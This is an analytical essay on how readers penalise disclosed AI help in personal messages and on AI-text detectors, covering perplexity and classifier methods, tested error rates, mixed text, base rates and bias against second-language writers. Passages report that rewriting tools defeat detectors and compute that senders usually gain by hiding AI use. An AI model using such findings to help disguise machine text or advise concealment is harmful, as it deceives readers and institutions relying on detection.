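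Joos and colleagues conclude that readers assume human authorship by default. Their design cannot fully establish this, because readers who distrusted every post equally would also have rated the two kinds alike. Zhu and Molnar could rule out such uniform distrust by comparing uninformed readers with readers who were told the author was human, but Joos and colleagues had no such group. 64% of their participants later said they had considered whether a post sounded like AI, though by then the researchers had raised the subject. The experiments therefore show no sign that default suspicion is rising, but the latest one could have missed a rise.

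*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI for messages more than they would themselves. However, they don't seem to apply this general suspicion to the message they are reading.

### What a label takes away

A label disclosing AI help could lower a reader's opinion of the sender in two ways. It might count against the sender, as rudeness would, or it might only make the message weaker evidence of the sender's kindness. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, separated these possibilities by including unkind messages. Participants imagined helping a friend, John, plan a neighbourhood event. John then sent a text either apologising to them or blaming them for the event's failure. Some participants also saw a note that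 John had written parts of the text with AI.

In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. From these ratings Khadpe and colleagues calculated

score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating),

so that 0.5 means the message does nothing to distinguish warm people from cold ones. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. If one treats the ratings as rough probabilities, the likelihood ratio of the apology fell from 3 to 1. The blaming message moved towards the middle too, from 0.39 to 0.50, although that change was small enough to be chance.

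A second study with 280 people added a thank-you and a boast. On a seven-point scale of warmth, the label lowered John's score from 5.83 to 4.75 for the apology and from 5.59 to 4.76 for the thank-you. His score rose slightly for the boast and the blame, but again by no more than chance could explain. This is good evidence that the label does not simply lower the sender's score whatever the message. John still scored higher for the labelled apology than for the labelled blame, so the apology probably kept some value as evidence, despite the 0.50 in the first study.

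Participants were also fairly charitable about John's motives. Of the 145 reasons they gave for his using AI, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, 11 that he was lazy, and only 9 that he lacked regard for the other person. Zhu and Molnar's participants were much harsher about Alex and used words such as "lazy" and "insincere", probably because John had help with parts of a message and Alex left all of it to a chatbot. A sender who could have written a few honest lines but didn't gives the reader some evidence of indifference.

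The penalty extends well beyond personal messages. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others, in which people consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) puts the number of participants at more than 5,000. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages are not on the same scale as Zhu and Molnar's standard deviations, so the sizes of the penalties cannot be compared.

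Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a departure from the proper way to do the job. Effort and legitimacy can both matter, but a profession can change only its view of what is proper. Even if it came to accept AI use, a text drafted in a minute would still have taken less effort than one that took an evening.

### The disclosure trap

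Most people say that writers should disclose their use of AI. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, and told them that the sender had written it alone, written it with AI help, or had AI write all of it. Participants rated the importance of disclosure at 5.4 out of 7. Their ratings suggest that disclosure lowers their view of a text, although on average they said it would leave that view about the same. For the social media post, trust in the sender was 5.59 when participants were told the sender wrote it alone, 4.80 with AI help and 4.15 when AI wrote all of it.

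A sender who has used AI therefore usually does better by keeping quiet. On the scale in Zhu and Molnar's table, admitting it earns −0.94 and silence earns 0.43. Silence carries a risk of exposure, and Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by somebody else costs more trust than admission does. Suppose that exposure would lower the reader's impression to −2. If *q* is the chance of exposure, silence is still the better bet when

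0.43(1 − *q*) − 2*q* > −0.94,

which holds for any chance below about 56%. For a single thank-you note the real chance is surely far lower. Old friends face a different calculation, because they exchange many messages and one discovery can spoil all of them. With a 3% chance of discovery each time, somebody who sends twenty such messages has a 46% chance of being found out at least once.

The standard economic argument is that disclosure should spread by itself when sellers can prove the quality of their goods. The best sellers do so first. Buyers then think worse of those who stay silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The argument fails for personal letters because writers cannot easily prove that they worked unaided and readers do not think worse of those who say nothing. A person who wrote her own apology can say so, but someone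 who used a machine could easily make the same claim.

Voluntary disclosure of AI use tends to unravel. Suppose three writers used a model for 10%, 50% and 100% of a letter, and each would disclose this if the penalty matched the help they received. A reader who sees only "written with AI" assumes the average, 53%. The writer who used it for 10% is penalized for five times as much help as she received, so she stops disclosing. The average for the other two is 75%, so the writer who used it for 50% stops as well. In practice, readers may assume the worst from the start. Sahebi and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people assumed that headlines labelled as AI-generated were entirely the work of a machine. More precise labels might help a little, but Schilke and Reimann still found a loss of trust when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that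 a human had checked its output.

According to Setionago, people view open use of AI more favourably than secret use when they compare the two directly. Someone reading a single message makes no such comparison. A law requiring senders to label machine text would remove their choice about whether to disclose it, but Schilke and Reimann found that mandatory disclosure lowered trust too.

### Whether the penalty will last

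How far readers' opinions of a sender fall when they learn of AI use depends partly on the type of message. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) had 261 Japanese readers rate the writers of various texts, then rate them again after being told that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100% of each text. A model had in fact written all of them. Opinions fell further when the stated percentage was higher. Ratings of how caring the writer was fell by about half a point more, on a seven-point scale, for letters to friends and benefactors than for descriptive writing such as an encyclopedia entry, while ratings of competence fell less. One reader, told that 10% of an apology came from AI, questioned whether it was sincere. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*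 summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants, who minded AI much more in love letters, apologies and wedding vows than in computer code or schedules.

For practical messages, some AI help may not reduce trust in the sender. In the study by Sahebi and colleagues, trust in the sender of a work email was 5.53 without AI and 5.38 with AI help, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust dropped to 4.11 when AI had written the whole email, about as low as for the social media post. Because an email has a practical purpose, readers seem to excuse AI help more than they excuse handing over the entire task. This tolerance doesn't extend to condolence notes, since the penalty for using AI is largest when a message exists mainly to show care.

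The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes normal. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI reacted less badly to disclosure, and Molnar reports slightly smaller penalties from frequent users. Schilke and Reimann found a weaker but still present penalty among people who view technology favourably. These studies all compare different people at one time, however. Early adopters may always have minded AI less, so other people will not necessarily come to mind it less as they start using it.

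If the penalty for disclosing AI use disappeared, that would not necessarily be good news. The penalty is the difference between how readers judge messages labelled as AI-written and how they judge unlabelled ones. It could disappear because readers came to think better of people who use AI, or because they came to judge every message as they now judge a labelled one. In the second case, an unlabelled apology would show no more care than a labelled one.

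The most appealing defence of AI in personal letters is that directing and revising a model can itself show care. Someone who struggles to start a letter may spend an evening rejecting drafts and adding memories, and put more into the result than a fluent writer puts into an unaided letter. The reasons readers gave for John's use of AI suggest that many have some sympathy with this view. Zhu and Molnar cite a study by Glikson and Asscher in which AI damaged an apology less when the sender had used it only to translate or correct grammar. But Claessens and colleagues found that people judged AI users as lazier and less caring even when the users had finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it.

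Readers have some grounds for discounting the effort behind a text, because they cannot see it. A letter that took three hours of revision may look much like the model's first draft. The sender can describe that work, but senders are unreliable judges of their own contribution. Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work* describes studies with more than 5,000 participants, which found that people overestimate their share of the texts they produce with AI and believe they used it only for inspiration. A sender may therefore sincerely but wrongly claim to have done most of the work, and the recipient cannot tell that claim from an accurate one.

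## How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Some readers use detection software because senders' accounts of how they wrote their texts are unreliable. A detector usually produces a score between 0 and 1. Its maker or user picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as machine written.

Suppose a school puts 1,000 essays by pupils and 1,000 by a chatbot through a detector, which flags 10 of the pupils' essays and 950 of the chatbot's. The detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags as machine written, is 1%. Its false-negative rate, the share of machine-written texts it fails to flag, is 5%. If the school raises the threshold for flagging an essay, the detector will flag fewer of the pupils' essays but miss more of the chatbot's.

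In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas measured this trade-off for three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. They took 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news stories, novels, reviews and résumés, and had each of four language models write matching passages. The table compares a lenient threshold of 0.1 with a strict one of 0.9. The last two columns cover passages by Claude Opus 4, the model whose writing GPTZero and Originality.ai missed most often.

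| Detector | Human text flagged at 0.1 | Human text flagged at 0.9 | AI text missed at 0.1 | AI text missed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 29.9% | 42.4% |

The threshold matters a great deal for Originality.ai but hardly at all for GPTZero, probably because GPTZero scores nearly every passage close to 0 or 1. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the threshold separately for each genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the machine-written passages in every genre, whichever model wrote them. Its best threshold for novels was 0.003. But they tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used to count errors, so these error rates are lower than an ordinary customer would get.

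A score of 0.5 from one company's detector may mean something quite different from a 0.5 from another's, so Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions start from the errors they can tolerate. A school might accept at most 0.5% false positives, adjust each detector to meet that limit, and then compare how much machine text each one misses. In their test, only Pangram could meet such a strict limit without missing much more machine text.

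### Scoring how predictable the words are

One way to build a detector relies on how language models write. At each step, a model gives every possible next word a probability, and it mostly picks words that it considers likely. A detector can therefore run a finished text through a language model and check how probable each word was, given the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

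perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely words each time. If a person wrote a phrase whose words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.02, the perplexity would be about 14. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Some also measure how much predictability varies across a text, which they call burstiness, because people tend to mix predictable sentences with odd ones. GPTZero uses both measures, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three detectors in 2026.

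The weakness of this design is that text can be predictable for other reasons. The US Constitution appears many times in the training data of language models, so a model given "in Order to form a more perfect" predicts "Union" with near certainty, and the whole document has extremely low perplexity. Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, mentions that GPTZero labelled the Constitution as AI generated. Any widely copied text can cause the same error. So can plain, conventional prose that is not in the training data, which may make detectors unfair to writers with a smaller vocabulary.

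### Training a classifier on its own mistakes

Pangram uses a neural network that learns the difference between human and machine writing from examples, rather than using perplexity. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), by the company's founders, Emi and Spero, describes how they train it. They start with texts known to be written by people and, for each one, ask a language model for a new text on the same subject, which they call a synthetic mirror. Without this pairing, the network might learn an irrelevant difference. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the machine examples were school essays, it would learn to tell reviews from essays.

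After a first round of training, the developers run the network on a much larger set of human writing and collect the passages it wrongly flags. They generate a mirror for each passage, add the new pairs to the training examples, and train the network again. If it flagged a stiff legal notice, for example, it now has to distinguish that notice from a machine-written one on the same matter. Stiffness no longer helps, so training pushes it towards a better clue. The developers repeat the cycle to lower the false-positive rate. Engineers call this hard negative mining, because the "negatives" are human texts and the "hard" ones are those the network misclassifies. Newer versions also learn from human texts that a model has partly edited (Ronacher, 2026, *Interpreting Pangram*).

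Nobody fully knows which clues the network uses. The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away* summarises an interview in which Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, called the network a black box that picks up patterns in how a language model organises a document. A teacher who asks why Pangram flagged an essay can get a list of suspicious phrases, but those phrases did not necessarily produce the score.

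A classifier's accuracy also depends heavily on the examples it learns from. Jabarian and Imas tested a free classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. At a threshold of 0.5, it marked 95% of their human passages as machine written. One detector's results are therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both have the same basic design.

### Why detectors got a bad name

OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, so it was less than three times as likely to flag a machine-written text as a human one. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detection tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable".

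Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, relied on that verdict when he criticised Pangram. After an argument with Spero on social media, he reread the technical literature and interviewed independent computer scientists. He then added a correction saying that Pangram is quite accurate on text that comes entirely from a major model, even in short passages, though he still distrusts company error rates as a guide to ordinary use. His change of mind is reasonable because the 2023 tests, though fair assessments of the tools available then, are a poor guide to the best current detectors.

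### Purely human and purely machine text

Epoch AI's test is the most useful recent one, because it used current models and each detector's default settings. Epoch AI took 495 passages, each about 500 words long and published before 2022, from 99 well-known writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. It then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages on similar subjects, some from a plain request of a few words and others in imitation of a particular author's style.

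| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Style imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

All three detectors caught almost everything that a model wrote in its usual style, but they missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations. Most of the misses were imitations of scientific writing, perhaps because its strict conventions leave less room for a model's typical patterns to show. Originality.ai's false positives were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human-written passages.

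As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no errors on *n* independent texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. For 495 passages that is 0.6%, and Epoch AI's passages were not fully independent because it took five from each author. Pangram's makers claim far lower rates. Ronacher reports the company's figures as 0.0041% for false positives and 0.34% for missed machine text, while Spero more recently cited 1 false positive in 10,000, or 0.01%. Confirming even the higher of these two false-positive rates would take about 30,000 human texts with no errors.

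Larger tests by other people come close to it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram on 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period, and it flagged two, or about 1 in 10,000. A freely available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026), who works on the discussion site LessWrong, looked hard for mistakes because there was a reward for finding them. Ruby picked 1,226 passages from before 2020 that seemed especially likely to trigger Pangram, and it flagged none. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle tested 278 responses that students had written before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram flagged none of those either.

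These tests use old texts because nobody could have used ChatGPT to write them, but this has drawbacks. A detector might recognise an old text because it appeared in the training examples. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), by the moderator of a romance-reading community, treats this as a separate risk to test for. It is less of a concern for obscure student responses than for famous novels. People may also write differently now than in 2019. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which asked general-purpose language models to judge who wrote a text, found almost no false positives among 9,687 human documents, but the rate was higher for newer ones.

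Detectors do worse on several other kinds of text:

- Short passages contain less evidence. Among human-written restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. A text message apologising for a cancelled dinner may well be that short.
- In languages other than English, Pangram missed 29% of the machine-written texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The free detector missed 64%.
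- Mathematics is difficult for simple methods. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the best of a group of simple classifiers caught only 31% of proofs by leading models when its false-positive rate had to stay at 0.1%. Reading the text from a scanned page made matters worse, since scanning software can add symbols that are typical of AI output.

Detectors miss more machine text when someone deliberately tries to evade them. When Jabarian and Imas passed the machine texts through a commercial tool designed to defeat detectors, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that both Pangram and GPTZero missed over 96% of machine-rewritten scientific abstracts after similar treatment. The two tests used different texts, so they do not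 show how quickly evasion has improved, but a low miss rate on ordinary machine text is a poor guide to how often a detector will miss text altered to evade it.

### Mixed text

Many people ask a model for a better opening, have it correct a draft, or rewrite half of its output themselves, without trying to evade detection. These mixed texts are the main weakness of detectors, and in December 2026 Spero warned Pangram's users about them. In the company's own test, Pangram classified only 65.17% of mixed texts correctly. It labelled almost 28% as human and about 7% as entirely machine written. Where human and machine sentences alternated, it assigned 75% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right source. These figures come from *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다* (송, 2026), a Korean news story that relays a report by The Decoder.

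A verdict of "human" is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from the false-positive figures. Pangram gives it to nearly all purely human texts but also to about 28% of mixed ones, so the likelihood ratio is only between 3 and 4. A reader who wants to know whether a friend wrote every word of a letter cannot learn much from this verdict unless the reader already had little reason to suspect AI help.

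Spero's figure for purely machine-written text, an error rate below 2%, also needs some care because it covers any text that a model first generated from a prompt. The score can fall if the user wrote a very detailed prompt or gave the model several rounds of feedback, though it is debatable whether such text is still purely machine written.

The categories have no natural boundaries, and Spero admits in *Introducing AI Assistance Detection* that drawing the lines between them is "more of an art than a science". Pangram 3.0 sorts text into four levels, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. Light assistance means corrections to spelling and grammar or a translation, and moderate assistance means that a model rewrote larger parts or added material of its own. Free users see only two labels, which count light assistance as human and moderate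 assistance as AI generated, so a small difference in editing can switch the label they see.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The study counts these flags as false positives because a person wrote the original abstracts and many guidelines allow such editing. That is right if a university wants to know who did the thinking, but the detectors were correct if it wants to know whether a model shaped the wording. The detectors also flagged 9–15% of recent abstracts that the researchers had not edited, but some of those authors had probably used AI, so this is not a reliable error rate either.

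General-purpose models have the same difficulty. In *Frontier models need only one text*, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon judged separately whether a document's ideas and its prose came from a person or a machine. They were right about the prose 98–99% of the time, about as often as Pangram, when the test excluded documents in which a model had written up a person's ideas. Their accuracy fell to 94–95% when the test included those documents. They were right about the origin of the ideas, which a teacher may care about most, 89–90% of the time.

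Treating any sign of AI as grounds for suspicion increases false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both seldom labeled an essay "AI" but marked many more as "mixed". Counting mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI use raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

### Verdicts that change

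A detector can give conflicting results for the same text. In July 2026 a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI for part of a long post. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer recounts that the detector Pangram classified the 300-word section as 100% machine written and the whole 5,000-word essay as 100% human, both with high confidence. When he divided the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human too. DeBoer says he never uses AI for his writing.

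He then added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 words he had published in 2017. About 23% of the result was machine written, but Pangram put the figure at 100%. This percentage is supposed to be the share of the text that came from a machine, though many people misread it as the detector's confidence. In dozens of similar trials, every figure he got was either 0% or 100%.

How Pangram handles length probably explains part of this. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of financial analysts' reports, says that Pangram divides documents of more than 400 words into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores. DeBoer's 310-word mixture was short enough to get a single verdict. In a longer document, how a sentence is classified can depend on the other sentences in its segment. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that sentences changed category when only the text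 around them had changed. It also describes an article that openly quoted passages by ChatGPT, some of which Pangram classified as human with high confidence.

This helps explain the contradictions, but it doesn't tell a reader which verdict to believe. The whole essay gives a detector more evidence than one section does, but averaging over 5,000 words could hide 300 that a machine wrote. An accuser can keep cutting a text into pieces until one gets flagged, and each piece is another chance for a false positive.

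Verdicts can also change between scans. Requarth describes how James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal* rechecked three opinion articles that University of Maryland researchers had listed in a database as fully or partly AI generated. Of the two labelled "mixed", one came out as entirely human and the other as entirely AI. The one labelled "AI" came out as 44% AI. A software update between the two scans might explain the differences, since companies can change their detectors without notice. Even so, a writer whose reputation depends on the result would not know which verdict to answer.

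Requarth points out that four of the Maryland study's co-authors worked for Pangram. The study used Pangram's detector to estimate that 9% of American newspaper articles contain AI text. The founders' technical report and the 65.17% figure also come from the company, although it had little to gain from publishing that figure. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest.

The dispute that led to Spero's warning also involved mixed text. LessWrong had rejected a post by the programmer Eric Raymond after Pangram flagged parts of it. Raymond said he had written the post himself and used AI only for research, and that the detector had marked almost exactly the wrong parts. EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (2026) reports Spero's reply that bullet points may have made Pangram overestimate the share of AI text.

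### Whether detection must fail in the end

In 2023 Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland argued that better models would eventually make detection impossible. Their argument applies to every possible detector. Imagine all the texts that people might write and all the texts that models might write, each with its own probability. Any detector, however it works, picks out some set of texts to flag. Let *d* be the largest difference that any such set can have between its probability under machine writing and its probability under human writing. Mathematicians call this the total variation distance. It is 1 if the two kinds of writing never overlap and 0 if they are identical. It follows that

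share of machine texts flagged − share of human texts flagged ≤ *d*.

If *d* is 0.1 and a school accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of machine-written essays. Sadasivan and colleagues stated the limit in terms of a common measure of accuracy, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one:

probability of ranking the pair correctly ≤ 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2.

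For a *d* of 0.1 this is about 0.6, and for a *d* of 0 it is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. The mathematics is sound, but the prediction that *d* will approach 0 is a separate claim about the future of writing. Requarth gives two reasons to expect *d* to shrink: models are getting better at imitating individuals, and people are picking up the models' habits.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, also at Maryland, replied that small differences add up over a longer sample. Suppose that 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human sentences have a certain feature, such as ending on an abstract noun. One sentence tells the reader almost nothing. In 100 sentences, a machine will produce about 55 with the feature and a person about 45, and a detector that draws the line at 50 will be wrong about 16% of the time. With 1,000 sentences it will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. In general, if *d* is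 the distance for one sentence, the distance for *n* independent sentences is at least

1 − 2 × exp(−*nd*²/2),

which approaches 1 as *n* grows, unless *d* is exactly 0.

The reply works better for a novel than for a condolence note, which may have only ten sentences. It also assumes that sentences are independent, but sentences by the same author are not. If somebody naturally ends most sentences with abstract nouns, 1,000 sentences will only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. Mixed text also breaks the assumption, because its sentences don't all come from the same source.

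The results from 2026 so far support the reply. No detector can outperform *d*, so a detector's success sets a minimum for *d*. Pangram caught all of Epoch AI's plainly prompted passages and flagged no human ones, which puts *d* close to 1 for ordinary machine prose of about 500 words, even from models far more capable than those of 2023. Models have become much better at writing without becoming much more like any particular person. Spero's explanation, in the interview with The Decoder, is that a hundred arguments from a model will all be rather similar, while a hundred people would disagree in many more ways. Better models also make better detectors, as *Frontier models need only one text* shows for general-purpose models.

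The gap is narrower when a model imitates a particular author. Pangram's 90% success rate on the imitations implies a *d* of at least about 0.9, but it caught only 17 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientific writing, which implies only that *d* is at least about 0.5 there. A better detector might catch the rest, so these misses do not prove that the texts have converged. If they do converge, conventional scientific prose is a likely place for it to happen first.

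## What a positive result proves, and who is wrongly flagged

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that a person wrote it. She can't work this out from the detector's false-positive rate alone, because the answer also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the essays being checked that are machine-written.

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 10 of which a chatbot wrote, with a detector that catches 90% of machine text. It flags 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 0.6%, it also flags about 6 of the 990 essays that pupils wrote themselves, so about 60% of its flags (9 of 15) are right. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, the detector wrongly flags about 0.1 essays on average, and about 99% of its flags are right.

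Bayes' rule gives the same answers. A flag from the weaker detector has a likelihood ratio of 90/0.6 = 150, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 1.5 to 1. The stronger detector's ratio is 9,000. The table shows how often a flag is right at other base rates, again for detectors that catch 90% of machine text.

| Share of texts that are machine written | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 0.6% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
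|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 90% |
| 1% | 15% | 60% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.99% |

Teachers rarely know the base rate, and it can change quickly. In Reagle's university course, Pangram flagged 42% of the sampled reading responses as AI or mixed in autumn 2025 and 6% the following spring, as Reagle reports. If those shares are close to the true base rates, about 93% of the flags from a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would have been correct in the autumn, but only 53% in the spring.

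### How much a perfect test score proves

The 0.6% is the highest rate that Epoch AI's 495 human passages leave plausible for Pangram and GPTZero, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. The rule follows from a short calculation. If a detector's true false-positive rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent human texts without an error is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 495 of them. Statisticians usually treat 5% as the limit of what is plausible. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of no errors on *n* texts, equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for the error rate *p*. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, so by the same rule their true error rates could be as high as 1.5%.

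Epoch AI's passages came from only 99 authors. If a detector that misreads an author's style does so in every passage, the test is closer to 99 independent trials, and the upper limit on the false positive rate rises to 3%. The true rates may be far lower. Pangram's probably is, because it flagged only two of the 20,100 older pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which makes a rate above about 0.03% unlikely for text of that kind.

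A low average false positive rate can also hide a group of writers who are wrongly flagged much more often. If the rate is 0.01% for nine in ten writers and 0.9% for the rest, the average is about 0.1%.

### Searching an archive for culprits

Suppose someone runs a million newspaper articles, 1,000 of them machine written, through a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It flags 900 of the machine-written articles and about 100 that people wrote. If that person publishes only the flagged articles, readers who know the false-positive rate may mistake it for the chance that a flagged journalist is innocent, which is about 1 in 10. In an archive from before 2020, practically every flagged article would be a false positive, however good the detector.

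In education too, even a low error rate produces many false flags because students write so many essays. Muhlbauer's *Writing Under Surveillance* repeats a university teaching centre's calculation that a false-positive rate of 1% across 22.35 million first-year college essays would produce 223,500 false flags a year. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 2,235. For a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree, the risk of at least one false flag is 21% at a rate of 0.6% and 0.4% at a rate of 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that errors fall at random. If errors fall mainly on certain writing styles, the risk is much higher for a few students and lower for most.

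### What a score of 30% means

Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, wrote a school assignment about the music she listens to. Her teacher sent her a screenshot from a detector that put the probability of AI use at 30.76%, and lowered her grade. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, she asked the teacher to try another detector and got no reply. Two months later, after meeting Ostovitz's mother, the teacher no longer believed the student had used AI.

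A detector's percentage score can mean different things. Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities use, reports the share of the text that its detector flags as likely to be machine written, so a score of 30% means about three sentences in ten. The company says scores of 20% or lower are less reliable. GPTZero reports a probability for the work as a whole, and its co-founder, Edward Tian, told NPR a score under 50% means the text is more likely to be human.

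A detector's probability score depends on the mix of human and machine texts its developers used to calibrate it, so even a well-calibrated score is not the chance that a particular student cheated. Suppose the developers used equal numbers of human and machine texts, and 30% of the texts that scored 30% were machine written. A score of 30% then has a likelihood ratio of 30/70, or about 0.43. In a class where 10% of essays are machine written, that score lowers the chance that an essay is machine written from 10% to about 4.5%. If the detector used on Ostovitz's work was calibrated this way, her score was evidence in her favour.

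A correct flag shows only that a model shaped the words. It doesn't show whether the model supplied the argument or tidied the grammar, whether the course allowed that, or how much time or care the writer put in. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article about Turnitin's figures, points out that a high score could reflect use that the student had disclosed.

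### Second-language writers

The belief that detectors are unfair to foreign students comes largely from one small experiment. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

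Liang and colleagues traced the difference to vocabulary. People with a smaller English vocabulary use common words more often, and language models predict common words more easily. The TOEFL essays therefore had low perplexity, the measure of predictability that many early detectors relied on. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's word choices, and the false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

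The word-choice experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, because it compares versions of the same essays. The gap between the two groups is harder to interpret, since the writers also differed in age and task. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on the outdated GPT-2.

Pangram does not use perplexity, and its founders say it has no such bias. Emi and Spero kept the same 91 TOEFL essays out of its training data and found no false positives among them. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school-age learners of English, and 0.09% of texts in another collection. With no errors in 91 essays, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.3%, but with none in 3,907 the limit is about 0.08%. This is strong evidence if the essays resemble what schools receive today, though the company ran the tests itself.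 Independent tests add little support, because Epoch AI tested well-known authors and Reagle did not report separate results for students writing in a second language.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the largest recent study, tested 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each in its original form and as revised by a native-speaking editor. It did not include Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin. The table shows results for five of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022.

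| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The choice of detector mattered far more than the editing. Professional editing made some detectors more likely to flag a text. It should have made all of them less likely to do so if plain English were the only cause of false positives. A researcher who pays an editor to avoid being flagged may therefore make a flag more likely. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it cannot show whether second-language writers are wrongly flagged more often. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the company that did the editing.

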